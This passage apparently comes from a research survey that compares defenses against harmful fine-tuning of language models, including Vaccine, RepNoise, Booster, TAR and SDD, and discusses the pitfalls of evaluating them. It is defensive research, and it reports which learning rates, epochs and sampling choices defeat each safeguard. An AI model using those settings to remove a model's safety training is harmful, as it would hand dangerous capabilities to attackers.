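Self-Degraded Defense (SDD) uses ordinary fine-tuning on unusual data. ZiXuan Chen and colleagues pair each harmful prompt $x_i$ with a high-quality but unrelated answer $b_i$, and minimize the loss $\sum_i -\log p(b_i \mid x_i; \theta)$. The defended model then responds to harmful requests with irrelevant but harmless text. To get harmful answers, an attacker has to undo this training, and the designers expect that doing so will also damage the model's general ability to follow instructions. This link between the attack and the damage is less direct than in SEAM, because the loss doesn't measure how an attack would affect harmless tasks.

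### The attacks behind the headline results

These gains can't be used to rank the defenses, partly because the same defense scored differently from paper to paper. When Llama-2-7B with Vaccine was fine-tuned on 1,000 film-review examples, 10% of them harmful, its harmfulness score was 48.2% in Vaccine's original paper, 28.3% in *Booster* and 23.8% in *Targeted Vaccine*. The ordinarily aligned model's score varied about as much, from 55.2% to 30.9%, so comparisons are mainly meaningful within a single paper.

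The number of training steps is also a poor guide to an attack's strength. The default Booster test ran for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, but each batch of ten contained one harmful example on average, so the model saw 100 different harmful examples 20 times each. The largest RepNoise test ran for 1,250 steps, but it used 10,000 different examples, all harmful, and a learning rate up to eight times higher. Rosati and colleagues found that one epoch at $10^{-5}$ did not make Llama-2-7B-Chat harmful even when it was undefended. The table gives the main reported result for each method above, with the defended model's score second.

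| Method | Assumed attacker | Attack tested | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Service customer; provider sets the training | Llama-2-7B; 1,000 examples, 5% harmful; learning rate $10^{-5}$; 20 epochs | Harmful answers: 52.6% → 42.8% |
| T-Vaccine | Service customer; provider sets the training | Llama-2-7B; 1,000 examples, 10% harmful; $10^{-5}$; 20 epochs | Harmful answers: 30.9% → 15.0% |
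| VAA | Service customer; provider sets the training | User fine-tuning on four tasks | Lower harmfulness than the compared defenses |
| RepNoise | Holder of the weights with a limited number of steps | Llama-2-7B-Chat; 10,000 harmful examples; $8 \times 10^{-5}$; one epoch | Harmfulness score (0 to 1): 0.73 → 0.12 |
| Booster | Service customer; provider sets the training | Llama-2-7B; 1,000 examples, 10% harmful; $10^{-5}$; 20 epochs | Harmful answers: 33.7% → 8.3% |
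| TAR, knowledge | Holder of the weights with limited compute | Llama-3-8B-Instruct; 26 attacks at various learning rates, most of 500 steps | Biosecurity accuracy: 70.5% → 35.2% (guessing: 25%) |
| TAR, refusals | Holder of the weights with limited compute | Llama-3-8B-Instruct; five fine-tuning attacks | Jailbreak success: 72.5% → 63.9% |

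## How to tell resistance from a misleading score

A low harmfulness score after an attack may mean that the defense worked, but it can have other causes. The attack may have been too weak to make any model harmful, so a tester needs to run it on an undefended model too. Fine-tuning may have left the model unable to write a coherent sentence, so the tester also needs to measure general ability. Or the model may give harmful answers that the test missed because of the judge, the prompt format or the decoding method, so the tester needs to try more than one of each.

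### The undefended control

Rosati and colleagues built their own attacks partly because one adapted from earlier work, using 100 harmful examples, had raised the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat's score only from 0.04 to 0.06. In an appendix, they attacked the model with and without RepNoise at eight learning rates and marked the scores of models whose output had become incoherent.

| Learning rate | Undefended | RepNoise | Interpretation |
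|---|---|---|---|
| $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.03 | 0.01 | Attack too weak to test anything |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.14 | 0.16 | Weak attack, no benefit from the defense |
| $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.72 | 0.00 (disfluent) | Defended model collapsed |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.75 | 0.04 | Resistance |
| $7 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.77 | 0.00 (disfluent) | Defended model collapsed |
| $9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.74 | 0.08 | Resistance |
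| $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.74 | 0.08 | Resistance |
| $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.00 (disfluent) | 0.00 (disfluent) | Attack ruined both models |

The middle column shows that only five of the eight tests are informative, because the undefended model became very harmful and stayed fluent only in those five. Without that column, RepNoise would seem to have passed all eight. RepNoise made a large difference in all five informative tests, but in two of them the defended model had broken down.

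In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combined Vaccine and Booster in one training procedure and compared the result with each method alone. They did not test an undefended model, as they acknowledge, so we can use their results to rank the three defenses but not to show that any of them was better than ordinary alignment.

Adding an undefended model as a control can make a defense's apparent benefit disappear. Hossain and colleagues tested Booster, SDD and two other defenses on TamperBench, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. After malicious attacks, the average harmfulness of each defended model was within 0.04 of its undefended counterpart's.

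The score before the attack matters too. Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with no added defense, scored 0.64 for harmfulness on the same benchmark before the attack and 0.90 after it, so much of its final harmfulness was already there.

### When a broken model looks safe

The zeros in the table come from how the judge works. Rosati and colleagues trained a classifier on answers that people had labeled safe or unsafe. Nonsense doesn't resemble an unsafe answer, so a model that has lost its capabilities can score better than one that refuses fluently.

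Rosati and colleagues caution that very low scores often came from "self-destructing" models whose output had completely degraded. This caution matters for RepNoise's results on other models, which look even stronger than those on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Llama-2-13B-Chat scored 0.00 after five of six attacks, and a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters never scored above 0.01, while its undefended version always scored at least 0.72.

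The published examples include both outcomes. When asked about stealing corn from the roadside, the 13-billion-parameter Llama model still explained after 1,000 attack steps that this is theft. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered after 500 steps that "corn corn is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". The two models scored 0.00 and 0.02 after this attack, so a reader could not tell them apart from the scores alone.

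Self-destruction defenses aim for collapse, so it isn't always a failure. But it is a weaker result than preserved refusals in two ways. A customer whose data accidentally contained harmful examples would also end up with a broken model. And an attacker may be able to avoid the collapse by changing a setting slightly, since the RepNoise model was disfluent at a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-5}$ and fluent at $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

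A defense can also damage a model before any attack. Qi and colleagues examined two released checkpoints (saved versions of the model's weights) trained with TAR to remove biosecurity knowledge, using a wider set of tests than the TAR paper did. The table gives some of their results in percent. The last two rows measure compliance with harmful requests, so lower is safer.

| Test | Original model | First TAR checkpoint | Second TAR checkpoint |
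|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The MMLU score fell by about ten points, which might be acceptable in exchange for strong protection. The GSM8K score fell so far that the model could no longer do grade-school mathematics. The difference is probably because MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model can do fairly well by ranking four letters, while GSM8K requires several sentences of working. Qi and colleagues found that the TAR models often wrote nonsense on such tasks. TAR also made the model more likely to answer harmful requests in general, possibly because the training had weakened its original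 tendency to refuse.

Hossain and colleagues confirmed the damage with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, on which the released TAR model scored about 18% and the undefended one about 45%. Eight points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. They also trained Llama models with two other defenses, T-Vaccine and CTRL, and the models' scores collapsed from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%. Even so, these defenses gave little protection, as average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. Hossain and colleagues used the default settings from the original papers on newer models, so better tuning might have lowered the scores less.

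Some side effects can be harder to notice than collapse. RepNoise had little effect on MMLU scores, but Rosati and colleagues also tried 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The share the model answered in full fell from 88% to 71%, mostly because it gave more partial refusals.

Evaluators also need to test the capability of models after an attack. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without limiting how much capability it could lose, full fine-tuning reduced its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model that has lost this much capability may agree to every harmful request but give little practical help.

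### Judges that disagree

Rosati and colleagues ran the same attack, with 10,000 harmful examples, on an undefended model and a RepNoise model, then gave both models' answers to each of four judges.

| Judge | Undefended, attacked | RepNoise, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Their own classifier (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini following a written policy (1 to 5) | 4.27 | 1.81 |
| Perspective API, a toxicity detector (0 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.02 |
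| OpenAI's moderation service (0 to 1) | 0.01 | 0.00 |

All four scoring methods put the models in the same order, which supports the claim that RepNoise helped. But a tester with only the moderation service would have concluded that the attack failed on both models. Its scores also correlated only weakly with the classifier's (0.17), while GPT-4o-mini's correlated strongly (0.77). One reason may be that moderation tools check for offensive language, and an answer can give dangerous help in polite words.

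A high score from the classifier doesn't prove that a model can give useful harmful advice. As a control, Rosati and colleagues attacked a network with random weights, which had never learned any language. After training on 10,000 harmful examples, it scored as high as 0.86, above every score for the undefended Llama model in the main tests. They explain that such a network learns to mimic the harmful text.

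Counting keywords takes less effort but is less reliable. Akram and colleagues fine-tuned their three defended models on 500 harmful examples and scored the answers to ten harmful prompts in several ways. One score, from 0 to 100, was based on the number of words associated with harm. For the model defended with Booster alone, this score fell from 27 to 19 during the attack, which would suggest that the model had become safer, but its refusal rate fell from 100% to 50%. The combined method's keyword score fell from 24 to 20, and its refusal rate fell to 20%. Akram and colleagues attribute the problem to refusals using some of the words on their list of harmful terms, so a proper refusal can score worse than a harmful answer.

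Different defenses did best on their other measures. OpenAI's moderation service rated the combined method safest, at 0.315 compared with 0.401 for Booster alone, but Booster alone kept the most refusals. They suggest that perturbing embeddings mainly affects what a model writes, and that Booster's penalty mainly preserves refusals. The evidence for this is thin, because with ten prompts each answer shifts the result by ten percentage points, and when they trained and attacked the combined model again with the same settings, it kept 40% of its refusals instead of 20%.

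When a model collapses into gibberish, a refusal count makes it look harmful, while a harmfulness classifier rates it as safe. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), the forerunner of TamperBench, counts an attack as successful whenever the answer contains no refusal keyword, and gibberish contains none. SafeTuneBed also uses GPT-4o-mini to rate harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a large gap between the two results is a good reason to read the answers.

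The toolkit's broader purpose is to let researchers test defenses under the same conditions. It supplies seven fine-tuning tasks, controlled proportions of harmful data, and common measures of safety and ability. Researchers needed this because, of 24 recent defenses that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, over 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that nobody else used.

Even a good judge can combine compliance and answer quality in a single score. TamperBench uses StrongREJECT, which scores an answer on whether it complies and on how specific and convincing it is. After attacks, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models usually scored higher than the base models, although both refused about equally often. The instruction-tuned models seem to have written more specific or convincing harmful answers. Someone who saw only the total score might conclude that their refusals were easier to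 remove.

### Greedy and sampled answers

At each position, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

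A higher $T$ makes the probabilities more equal and gives unlikely tokens a better chance.

Greedy decoding gives repeatable results, which is convenient for testing, but it can miss most of an attack's effect. Suppose that the first token decides whether a model refuses, and that an attack lowers the probability of a refusing token from 95% to 55%. The model still refuses every time under greedy decoding, but under sampling it now complies 45% of the time. Someone who samples ten answers has a $1 - 0.55^{10}$, or 99.7%, chance of getting at least one that complies.

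*The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding* (2026) reports that, after an attack, models defended with Booster look safe under greedy decoding but break down under sampling, which is how deployed models usually generate text. It calls this compliant leakage. The attack shifts probability from refusal tokens to compliant ones, but a refusal token remains the most likely, so greedy decoding still picks it. Booster's penalty applies to one simulated step, and the paper argues that it can't detect this gradual shift. The proposed remedy acts on the whole course of the attack, but it must be applied during fine-tuning, so it can't protect open weights.

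When Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise against three attacks, harmfulness scores were almost the same with nucleus sampling as with greedy decoding. Nucleus sampling picks each token from only the most probable ones, up to a set share of the total probability. The three scores were 0.13, 0.11 and 0.12 with greedy decoding, and 0.13, 0.09 and 0.12 with nucleus sampling.

The two findings are compatible. Rosati and colleagues found that RepNoise made harmful text much less probable than in the original model, so there may have been few compliant answers to sample. Booster, by contrast, doesn't require a high loss on harmful text. The RepNoise test was also fairly weak, because nucleus sampling excludes the least likely tokens. It supports relying on greedy-decoding scores for RepNoise under those attacks, but not for other defenses.

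The undefended control needs the same decoding as the defended model, because sampling weakens refusals even without an attack. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes how higher temperatures make models more likely to answer prompts they would refuse under greedy decoding. In the invented example, the model already had a 40% chance of complying at least once in ten draws before the attack. Comparing a sampled defended model with a greedy control would wrongly count the effect of sampling as a failure of the defense.

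### The format of the question

Qi and colleagues found that the first TAR biosecurity checkpoint still had much of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. Evaluators usually run WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, by giving the model a plain question and comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D as its next token. The checkpoint scored about 25% this way, the same as guessing.

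Qi and colleagues then put the same questions inside Llama 3's chat template, the standard markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The model now mostly replied in free text that didn't begin with an answer letter, so comparing the four letters at the first position was no longer a fair test. Instead, they had GPT-4o and human readers work out which option each reply had chosen. Accuracy was above 45% by either method, without any fine-tuning. The new format and the new way of reading answers revealed knowledge that a tester might otherwise have credited to a later attack.

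TAR's designers independently released a second checkpoint. They had found that the data meant to preserve harmless abilities contained many biology texts, which worked against removing biological knowledge, so they took these texts out. In the second checkpoint, accuracy no longer jumped with the chat template.

The repair made the model worse at answering ordinary biology questions. Qi and colleagues asked 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured how predictable the replies were to GPT-2, an older language model. High perplexity means unpredictable text, which is a rough sign of disfluency. Perplexity was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first checkpoint and 16.4 for the second, which often answered with garbled text. The second checkpoint did recover some reasoning and programming ability, but its removal of hazardous knowledge looked more thorough partly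 because it often broke down when biology came up.

### Averages over many attacks

TAR's main result for biosecurity was an average over 28 attacks, by Qi and colleagues' count. Twenty of them fine-tuned the model on the same biology dataset with different settings, and only two used LoRA. Those two largely defeated the defense, as the TAR paper reported, but they accounted for only 7% of the weight in the average.

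An invented example with the same proportions shows the effect. Suppose that 26 attacks leave a model at 25% accuracy, which is guessing, and two LoRA attacks raise it to 60%. The mean is

$$\frac{26 \times 25 + 2 \times 60}{28} = 27.5.$$

That looks like almost complete protection, but anyone who tries LoRA gets a model with 60% accuracy. The mean also depends on how many similar attacks the tester includes. With 98 failed attacks and the same two successes, it would be 25.7%, even though the defense would be no stronger. Averaging within each type of attack and then across the two types gives 42.5%.

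For a worst-case claim, the relevant result is the maximum, here 60%. Hossain and colleagues report both the maximum and the mean, and treat the mean over different kinds of attack as a sign of how much searching an attacker might have to do. The mean is useful for this narrower purpose only if the attacks tested resemble what attackers would try, and twenty variations on one dataset probably don't. Repeated runs of one attack raise a similar problem, since changing only the random seed can turn a failed attack into a successful one.

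### The tamper resistance integral

Most tests measure a model before and after an attack, and so can't distinguish a defense that fails at step 50 from one that lasts until step 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, test the model every 100 steps and combine safety and ability into one number. At step $t$ they compute

$$\text{TRS}(t) = \text{Safety}(t) \times \text{Capability}(t),$$

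where safety is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its mean accuracy on MMLU and two other general tests. The tamper resistance integral adds this score up over an attack of $T$ steps:

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{TRS}(t)\,dt.$$

The published values are all below 1, which implies that they are averages over the run, with the integral divided by $T$.

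Multiplying safety by ability penalizes collapse, because a model with no ability scores zero however safe it looks. A model must also be safe and capable at the same time to score well, whereas averaging each over the run and then multiplying would reward a model that was safe early on and capable later. Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models with four kinds of attack data for 500 steps, and the TAR model came last. Its integral was 0.145 in their results table and 0.161 in their text, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama model.

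TAR averaged 0.917 on safety but only 0.144 on capability. The safety score is suspicious because random guessing on four-option questions would get 75% wrong, for a safety of 0.75. A model that gets 92% wrong is probably failing to give a usable answer much of the time.

The integral reflects this collapse, but very different models can have the same value. In a hypothetical example, one model holds safety at 0.75 and capability at 0.4 throughout an attack, and another holds them at 0.5 and 0.6, so both score 0.30. The first does no better than guessing on hazardous questions and is poor at everything else. The second answers half the hazardous questions correctly and would be much more useful to an attacker.

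Averaging over time also counts moments that may not matter, since an attacker can save the model at several points and keep the best version. Readers need separate safety and capability curves to see when a defense failed.

A high integral also doesn't show that a defense caused the result. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model ranked first, at 0.358, without any of the tamper defenses under test. A model that never learned much hazardous biology can score well without being resistant to fine-tuning. The effect of the defenses is also hard to isolate, because the defended models were versions of Llama 3 and the undefended control was Llama 3.1. One defense, latent adversarial training, scored 0.321 against the control's 0.316, but changing the batch size alone moved the control's score by 0.022, more than four times that apparent gain.

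## Higher learning rates and longer training

The simplest way to strengthen a harmful fine-tuning attack is to raise the learning rate or train for longer, which requires no new data or technique. A fine-tuning provider can cap both but cannot set the caps too low, because customers' tasks also need a high enough learning rate and enough epochs to succeed.

### Vaccine outside its intended setting

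Rosati and colleagues ran their six attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat with several defenses besides RepNoise. They trained Vaccine with two limits on the size of its perturbations, $\rho = 1$ and $\rho = 10$. They also tested Security Vectors, in which the defender trains a LoRA on harmful data and keeps it attached and frozen while the attacker trains the rest of the model. The LoRA already makes the harmful loss low, so the attacker's training should change little. The table gives harmfulness scores, from 0 to 1, after one epoch on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples.

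| Learning rate and examples | Undefended | Vaccine, $\rho = 1$ | Vaccine, $\rho = 10$ | Security Vectors | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$, 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$, 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| $6 \times 10^{-5}$, 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| $6 \times 10^{-5}$, 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
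| $8 \times 10^{-5}$, 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| $8 \times 10^{-5}$, 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

Vaccine helped against the weakest attack, scoring 0.28 compared with 0.47 for the undefended model. Its advantage nearly vanished when the attack used either ten times as many examples or twice the learning rate. RepNoise never scored above 0.13. In the second test, where the attacker trained the model to write toxic text, Vaccine gave no protection even at the lowest learning rate (0.46, compared with 0.40 for the undefended model).

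A badly chosen perturbation size probably doesn't explain this. In the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues tried values of $\rho$ from 0.01 to 10. The harmfulness score was lowest at $\rho = 10$, where it was 44.2%, compared with 54.4% at $\rho = 0.01$. Rosati and colleagues also used $\rho = 10$, and it made almost no difference.

The difference in setting is a better explanation. Vaccine was designed for a provider that trains at $10^{-5}$ on mostly harmless data. Even the weakest attack in the table used three times that learning rate and only harmful data. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They describe Vaccine as a defense for someone who still controls the fine-tuning, whereas they were looking for one that works after the weights are released. Their comparison therefore doesn't refute the original claims about Vaccine, but it does show that we can't assume the same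 gains for a model with open weights.

Control over the training isn't always enough either. Security Vectors requires that control, but its protection still weakened steadily, with its score rising from 0.07 under the weakest attack to 0.66 under the strongest. Ordinary safety training did worse. Rosati and colleagues trained one model on refusals to 10,000 harmful questions, and after the weakest attack it scored 0.75, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model.

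### Where RepNoise breaks

The main RepNoise tests stop at a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$. In an appendix, Rosati and colleagues report that a higher learning rate or a second epoch of training can defeat the defense. With 10,000 examples and a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, one epoch raised the RepNoise model's score to 0.74, about as high as the undefended model scored in the main tests. A second epoch broke the defense only at learning rates of $8 \times 10^{-5}$ and above. The table combines these results for attacks with 10,000 examples.

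| Learning rate | One epoch | Two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | Held (0.12) | Held |
| $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | Held (0.13) | Held |
| $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | Held (0.12) | Broke |
| $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | Broke (0.74) | Broke |

Rosati and colleagues' comparison of eight learning rates, in a different appendix, skips the range where a one-epoch attack succeeds. It goes from $10^{-4}$, where RepNoise scored 0.08, to $5 \times 10^{-4}$, where both the defended and the undefended model produced broken text. The comparison therefore includes no learning rate at which the RepNoise model became harmful and stayed fluent. They say they chose the settings in the main tests to include some where other methods worked.

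The upper edge of the region is unclear. In the comparison of eight rates, the text has already collapsed at $5 \times 10^{-4}$, but in the account of the stronger attack, it collapses only above $8 \times 10^{-4}$.

RepNoise is meant to provide only weak resistance, so its value depends on whether an attacker can afford the extra training. Rosati and colleagues timed a one-epoch attack with 10,000 examples at 26 minutes on rented hardware, which cost 1.40 Canadian dollars for a full hour. A second epoch would fit within the same hour. The defense was effective in the sense that it forced the attacker to train for longer, but the added cost was too small to deter an attacker.

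The protection also failed abruptly. In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues repeated the six attacks on a model defended by RepNoise with 2,500 examples instead of 10,000. It scored between 0.10 and 0.12 after the first five attacks, then 0.68 after the sixth and strongest. A defended model whose scores barely change under five increasingly strong attacks may therefore be close to failing under the next.

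The defender also could not fix this by training for longer. When Rosati and colleagues ran the RepNoise training for two epochs instead of one, the score after the strongest of the main attacks rose from 0.12 to 0.78.

### Learning rates and epochs in a fine-tuning service

Rosati and colleagues tested Vaccine outside its intended setting, but some of its designers later tested it within that setting and also found that it failed. In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) varied the learning rate and the number of epochs on Llama-2-7B with ordinary alignment, Vaccine and RepNoise. The customer uploaded 5,000 examples of GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics task, mixed with harmful answers that made up 20% of the data, and the provider trained a LoRA for 20 epochs. The first three columns of results give the percentage of answers that a moderation model flagged as harmful.

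| Learning rate | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | RepNoise | Mathematics accuracy, ordinary alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 52.8 | 46.5 | 52.5 | 4.3 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 70.3 | 66.0 | 70.1 | 14.0 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 80.1 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 23.1 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 77.8 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 21.9 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 79.8 | 77.5 | 75.5 | 23.3 |

Vaccine's advantage was 6.3 points at the lowest learning rate and 4.3 at the next, and had almost disappeared at $10^{-5}$. A provider can't just use the lowest rate, because at $10^{-7}$ the model answered only 4.3% of the mathematics problems correctly (last column), and the customer would have paid for almost nothing. At learning rates high enough for the model to learn the task, Vaccine gave little or no benefit.

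The 6.3-point difference at $10^{-7}$ is also weak evidence of resistance. Training at that rate barely changed what the model could do, so the difference probably existed before fine-tuning began. Vaccine was still 2.2 points ahead on average across all five learning rates, almost entirely because of the two rates at which the model learned least.

The effect of the learning rate is also visible on the film-review task, on which Huang and colleagues ran similar tests in the two papers. Both include a run of 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful. In the Vaccine paper, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, they measured 60.0% harmful answers with ordinary alignment and 56.6% with Vaccine. In *Antidote*, at $10^{-4}$, they measured 76.9% and 79.0%, respectively. The match isn't perfect, since *Antidote* used a much larger LoRA and fewer epochs of alignment. But at the tenfold higher rate,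 both models gave far more harmful answers and Vaccine had no advantage.

RepNoise did little at any learning rate in these tests, which is hard to reconcile with its low harmfulness scores in Rosati and colleagues' own experiments. The starting model may explain part of the difference. *Antidote* starts with the base version of Llama-2-7B and aligns it on 5,000 safe examples, whereas the main RepNoise experiments start with the chat version, which Meta had already trained to refuse. Rosati and colleagues also tried RepNoise on the base version, where it lowered the harmfulness score from 0.58 to 0.08 before any attack. After an attack with 1,000 examples at a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$, the defended model scored 0.73 and the undefended one 0.74. RepNoise may therefore depend on the starting model already having strong refusals.

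The results for longer training are less informative. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, Huang and colleagues trained for between 1 and 40 epochs. Harmfulness scores after one epoch were 76.5% for ordinary alignment, 75.8% for Vaccine and 76.3% for RepNoise, and after 40 epochs they were 78.7%, 80.4% and 80.8%. Neither defense gave any real protection after one epoch, so the later epochs couldn't show whether longer training weakens them. Huang and colleagues also varied the number of epochs at $10^{-5}$, and report that harmfulness tended to rise with longer training.

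More epochs did weaken Lisa and LDIFS, two defenses that act during fine-tuning by holding the model close to its aligned state. Lisa's harmfulness score rose from 55.4% after one epoch to 75.0% after 40, and LDIFS's rose from 56.7% to 72.4%. LDIFS had kept its score down largely by preventing the model from learning, and the model's mathematics accuracy never passed 6.1% in these runs.

Huang and colleagues ran these sweeps to argue for their own method, Antidote, which repairs a model after fine-tuning. The provider runs harmful text through the fine-tuned model, ranks the weights by their size multiplied by the strength of the signals passing through them, and sets the highest-ranked ones to zero. Harmfulness still rose with the learning rate, from 53.5% to 68.8%, but stayed below the undefended model's at rates of $10^{-6}$ and above. Antidote reduced accuracy somewhat. At a learning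 rate of $10^{-5}$, accuracy was 17.5%, compared with 23.1% for ordinary alignment. Like any repair after fine-tuning, Antidote can only help a fine-tuning service. In the conference version of the paper, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) repeat that a large learning rate or many epochs can easily defeat earlier defenses.

The Vaccine paper offers less evidence about longer training. Huang and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, but they trained on 5,000 mathematics examples for 50 epochs because the model took longer to learn that task. This took 50,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for film reviews. Vaccine's advantage was 10.0 points on film reviews and 3.4 on mathematics. The defense may wear off with training, but the task and the amount of data also differed.

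### Telling delay from prevention

To tell whether a defense stopped a model from becoming harmful or only slowed the change, a reader needs measurements of harmfulness at many points in the fine-tuning run, both for the defended model and for an undefended one under the same attack.

Let $H_d(t)$ and $H_u(t)$ be the harmfulness of the defended and undefended models after $t$ steps. As before, $\phi$ is the highest harmfulness the defender will accept. Let $t_d(\phi)$ and $t_u(\phi)$ be the steps at which the two curves first pass it. A reader can then measure the vertical distance between the curves at one step, or compare how long each took to reach the same height:

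$$\text{gap}(t) = H_u(t) - H_d(t), \qquad \text{delay}(\phi) = \frac{t_d(\phi)}{t_u(\phi)}.$$

Most papers report the gap in harmfulness after a fixed amount of training. That gap can be very large even when the delay is small, because harmfulness often climbs steeply once it starts to rise. Suppose an undefended model's harmfulness rises in a straight line from 0.05 at step 200 to 0.75 at step 500, and a defended model makes the same climb between steps 600 and 900. The gap is 0.70 at step 550, which looks like nearly complete protection, but it is zero by step 1,000. With $\phi = 0.4$, the undefended model crosses the threshold at step 350 and the defended one at step 750, so the defense made the attacker train a little over twice as long.

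When a defense prevents the attack, the defended model's curve levels off below $\phi$ and stays there, even though the attacker's steps are still large enough to change the model. The model must also remain capable, because a collapsed model's curve can be just as flat. No finite run can prove that a curve will stay flat, but a run that continues long after the undefended model has become harmful is much better evidence than one that stops soon after.

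The published results give a rough estimate of how much RepNoise delays an attack. At a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$, the undefended model reached 0.74 after one epoch on 1,000 examples. The RepNoise model was still at 0.12 after one epoch on 10,000 examples, but the attack succeeded when Rosati and colleagues added a second epoch. RepNoise therefore made the attack take more than ten times as many steps, a substantial delay, but did not prevent it. The estimate is rough because it compares separate runs, and the longer runs also used more varied data.

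Vaccine's delay was smaller. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on 500 to 2,500 examples, 5% of them harmful, for 20 epochs, so runs with more examples were proportionally longer. With 2,500 examples, the Vaccine model gave harmful answers to 55.4% of the prompts. The ordinarily aligned model did so for 54.6% with 1,500 examples and 57.6% with 2,000, so by linear interpolation it would reach 55.4% with about 1,630. On this measure, the attack had to be roughly 1.5 times as long for the Vaccine model to give harmful answers at the same rate.

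Huang and colleagues also tracked the models' loss on the safe answers during fine-tuning. With ordinary alignment, the loss began to climb after about 1,500 steps, as the model started to forget its refusals. With Vaccine, it stayed low until the run ended. This could mean that Vaccine either prevented the climb or only delayed it, because a delay by a factor of three or more would have pushed the start of the climb past the end of a 4,000-step run.

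A logarithmic axis can also mislead readers, because equal distances on it represent equal ratios. A delay from 10 to 100 steps looks as wide as one from 300 to 3,000. Converting the distance back into steps shows how much more training the attacker needs.

### Six defenses under continued training

Zloczower and colleagues drew such curves for six defenses in the October 2026 version of *A Few Steps Further*: Vaccine, VAA, SAM-based unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. Together, these cover three of the four templates described earlier. They applied each defense to four open models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β.

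In every run, Zloczower and colleagues trained a LoRA on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, with no harmless data, for three epochs (3,375 steps). They used peak learning rates of $10^{-5}$, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. They tested six defenses on four models at all three rates, making 72 defended runs, and did three undefended runs per model for comparison.

They saved each model at 21 points between the first step and the last, spaced more closely early in the run. At each point, the model answered 1,000 harmful prompts that were not in the training data, and a StrongREJECT judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. To check for collapse, they also gave the model 600 multiple-choice questions from four general tests and averaged its accuracy across the four.

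Harmfulness was higher at the end of training than at the start in all 72 defended runs. The average increase was 0.372, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. The count of 72 includes increases of any size, so it doesn't show how many models became unsafe, and a rise of 0.022 could leave a model quite safe.

At the highest learning rate, six quite different defensive training methods made almost no difference to how harmful Llama-3.1 ended up. The defended models finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

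In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model, so most of these defenses did little to delay the rise and did not prevent it. The attacker didn't need to train for unusually long. One epoch here is 1,125 steps, fewer than the 2,000 in Booster's default test, though these steps used only harmful data and mostly higher learning rates.

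Some runs went differently, and interpreting them requires considering capability. The table gives the individual results that Zloczower and colleagues describe in detail, all at the highest learning rate.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | Capability, start → end | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 | The attack worked and the model lost no ability |
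| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 | The attack worked at some cost to ability |
| VAA, Qwen3 | Peak of 0.363, then 0.241 at the end | 0.455 → 0.255 | The model collapsed |
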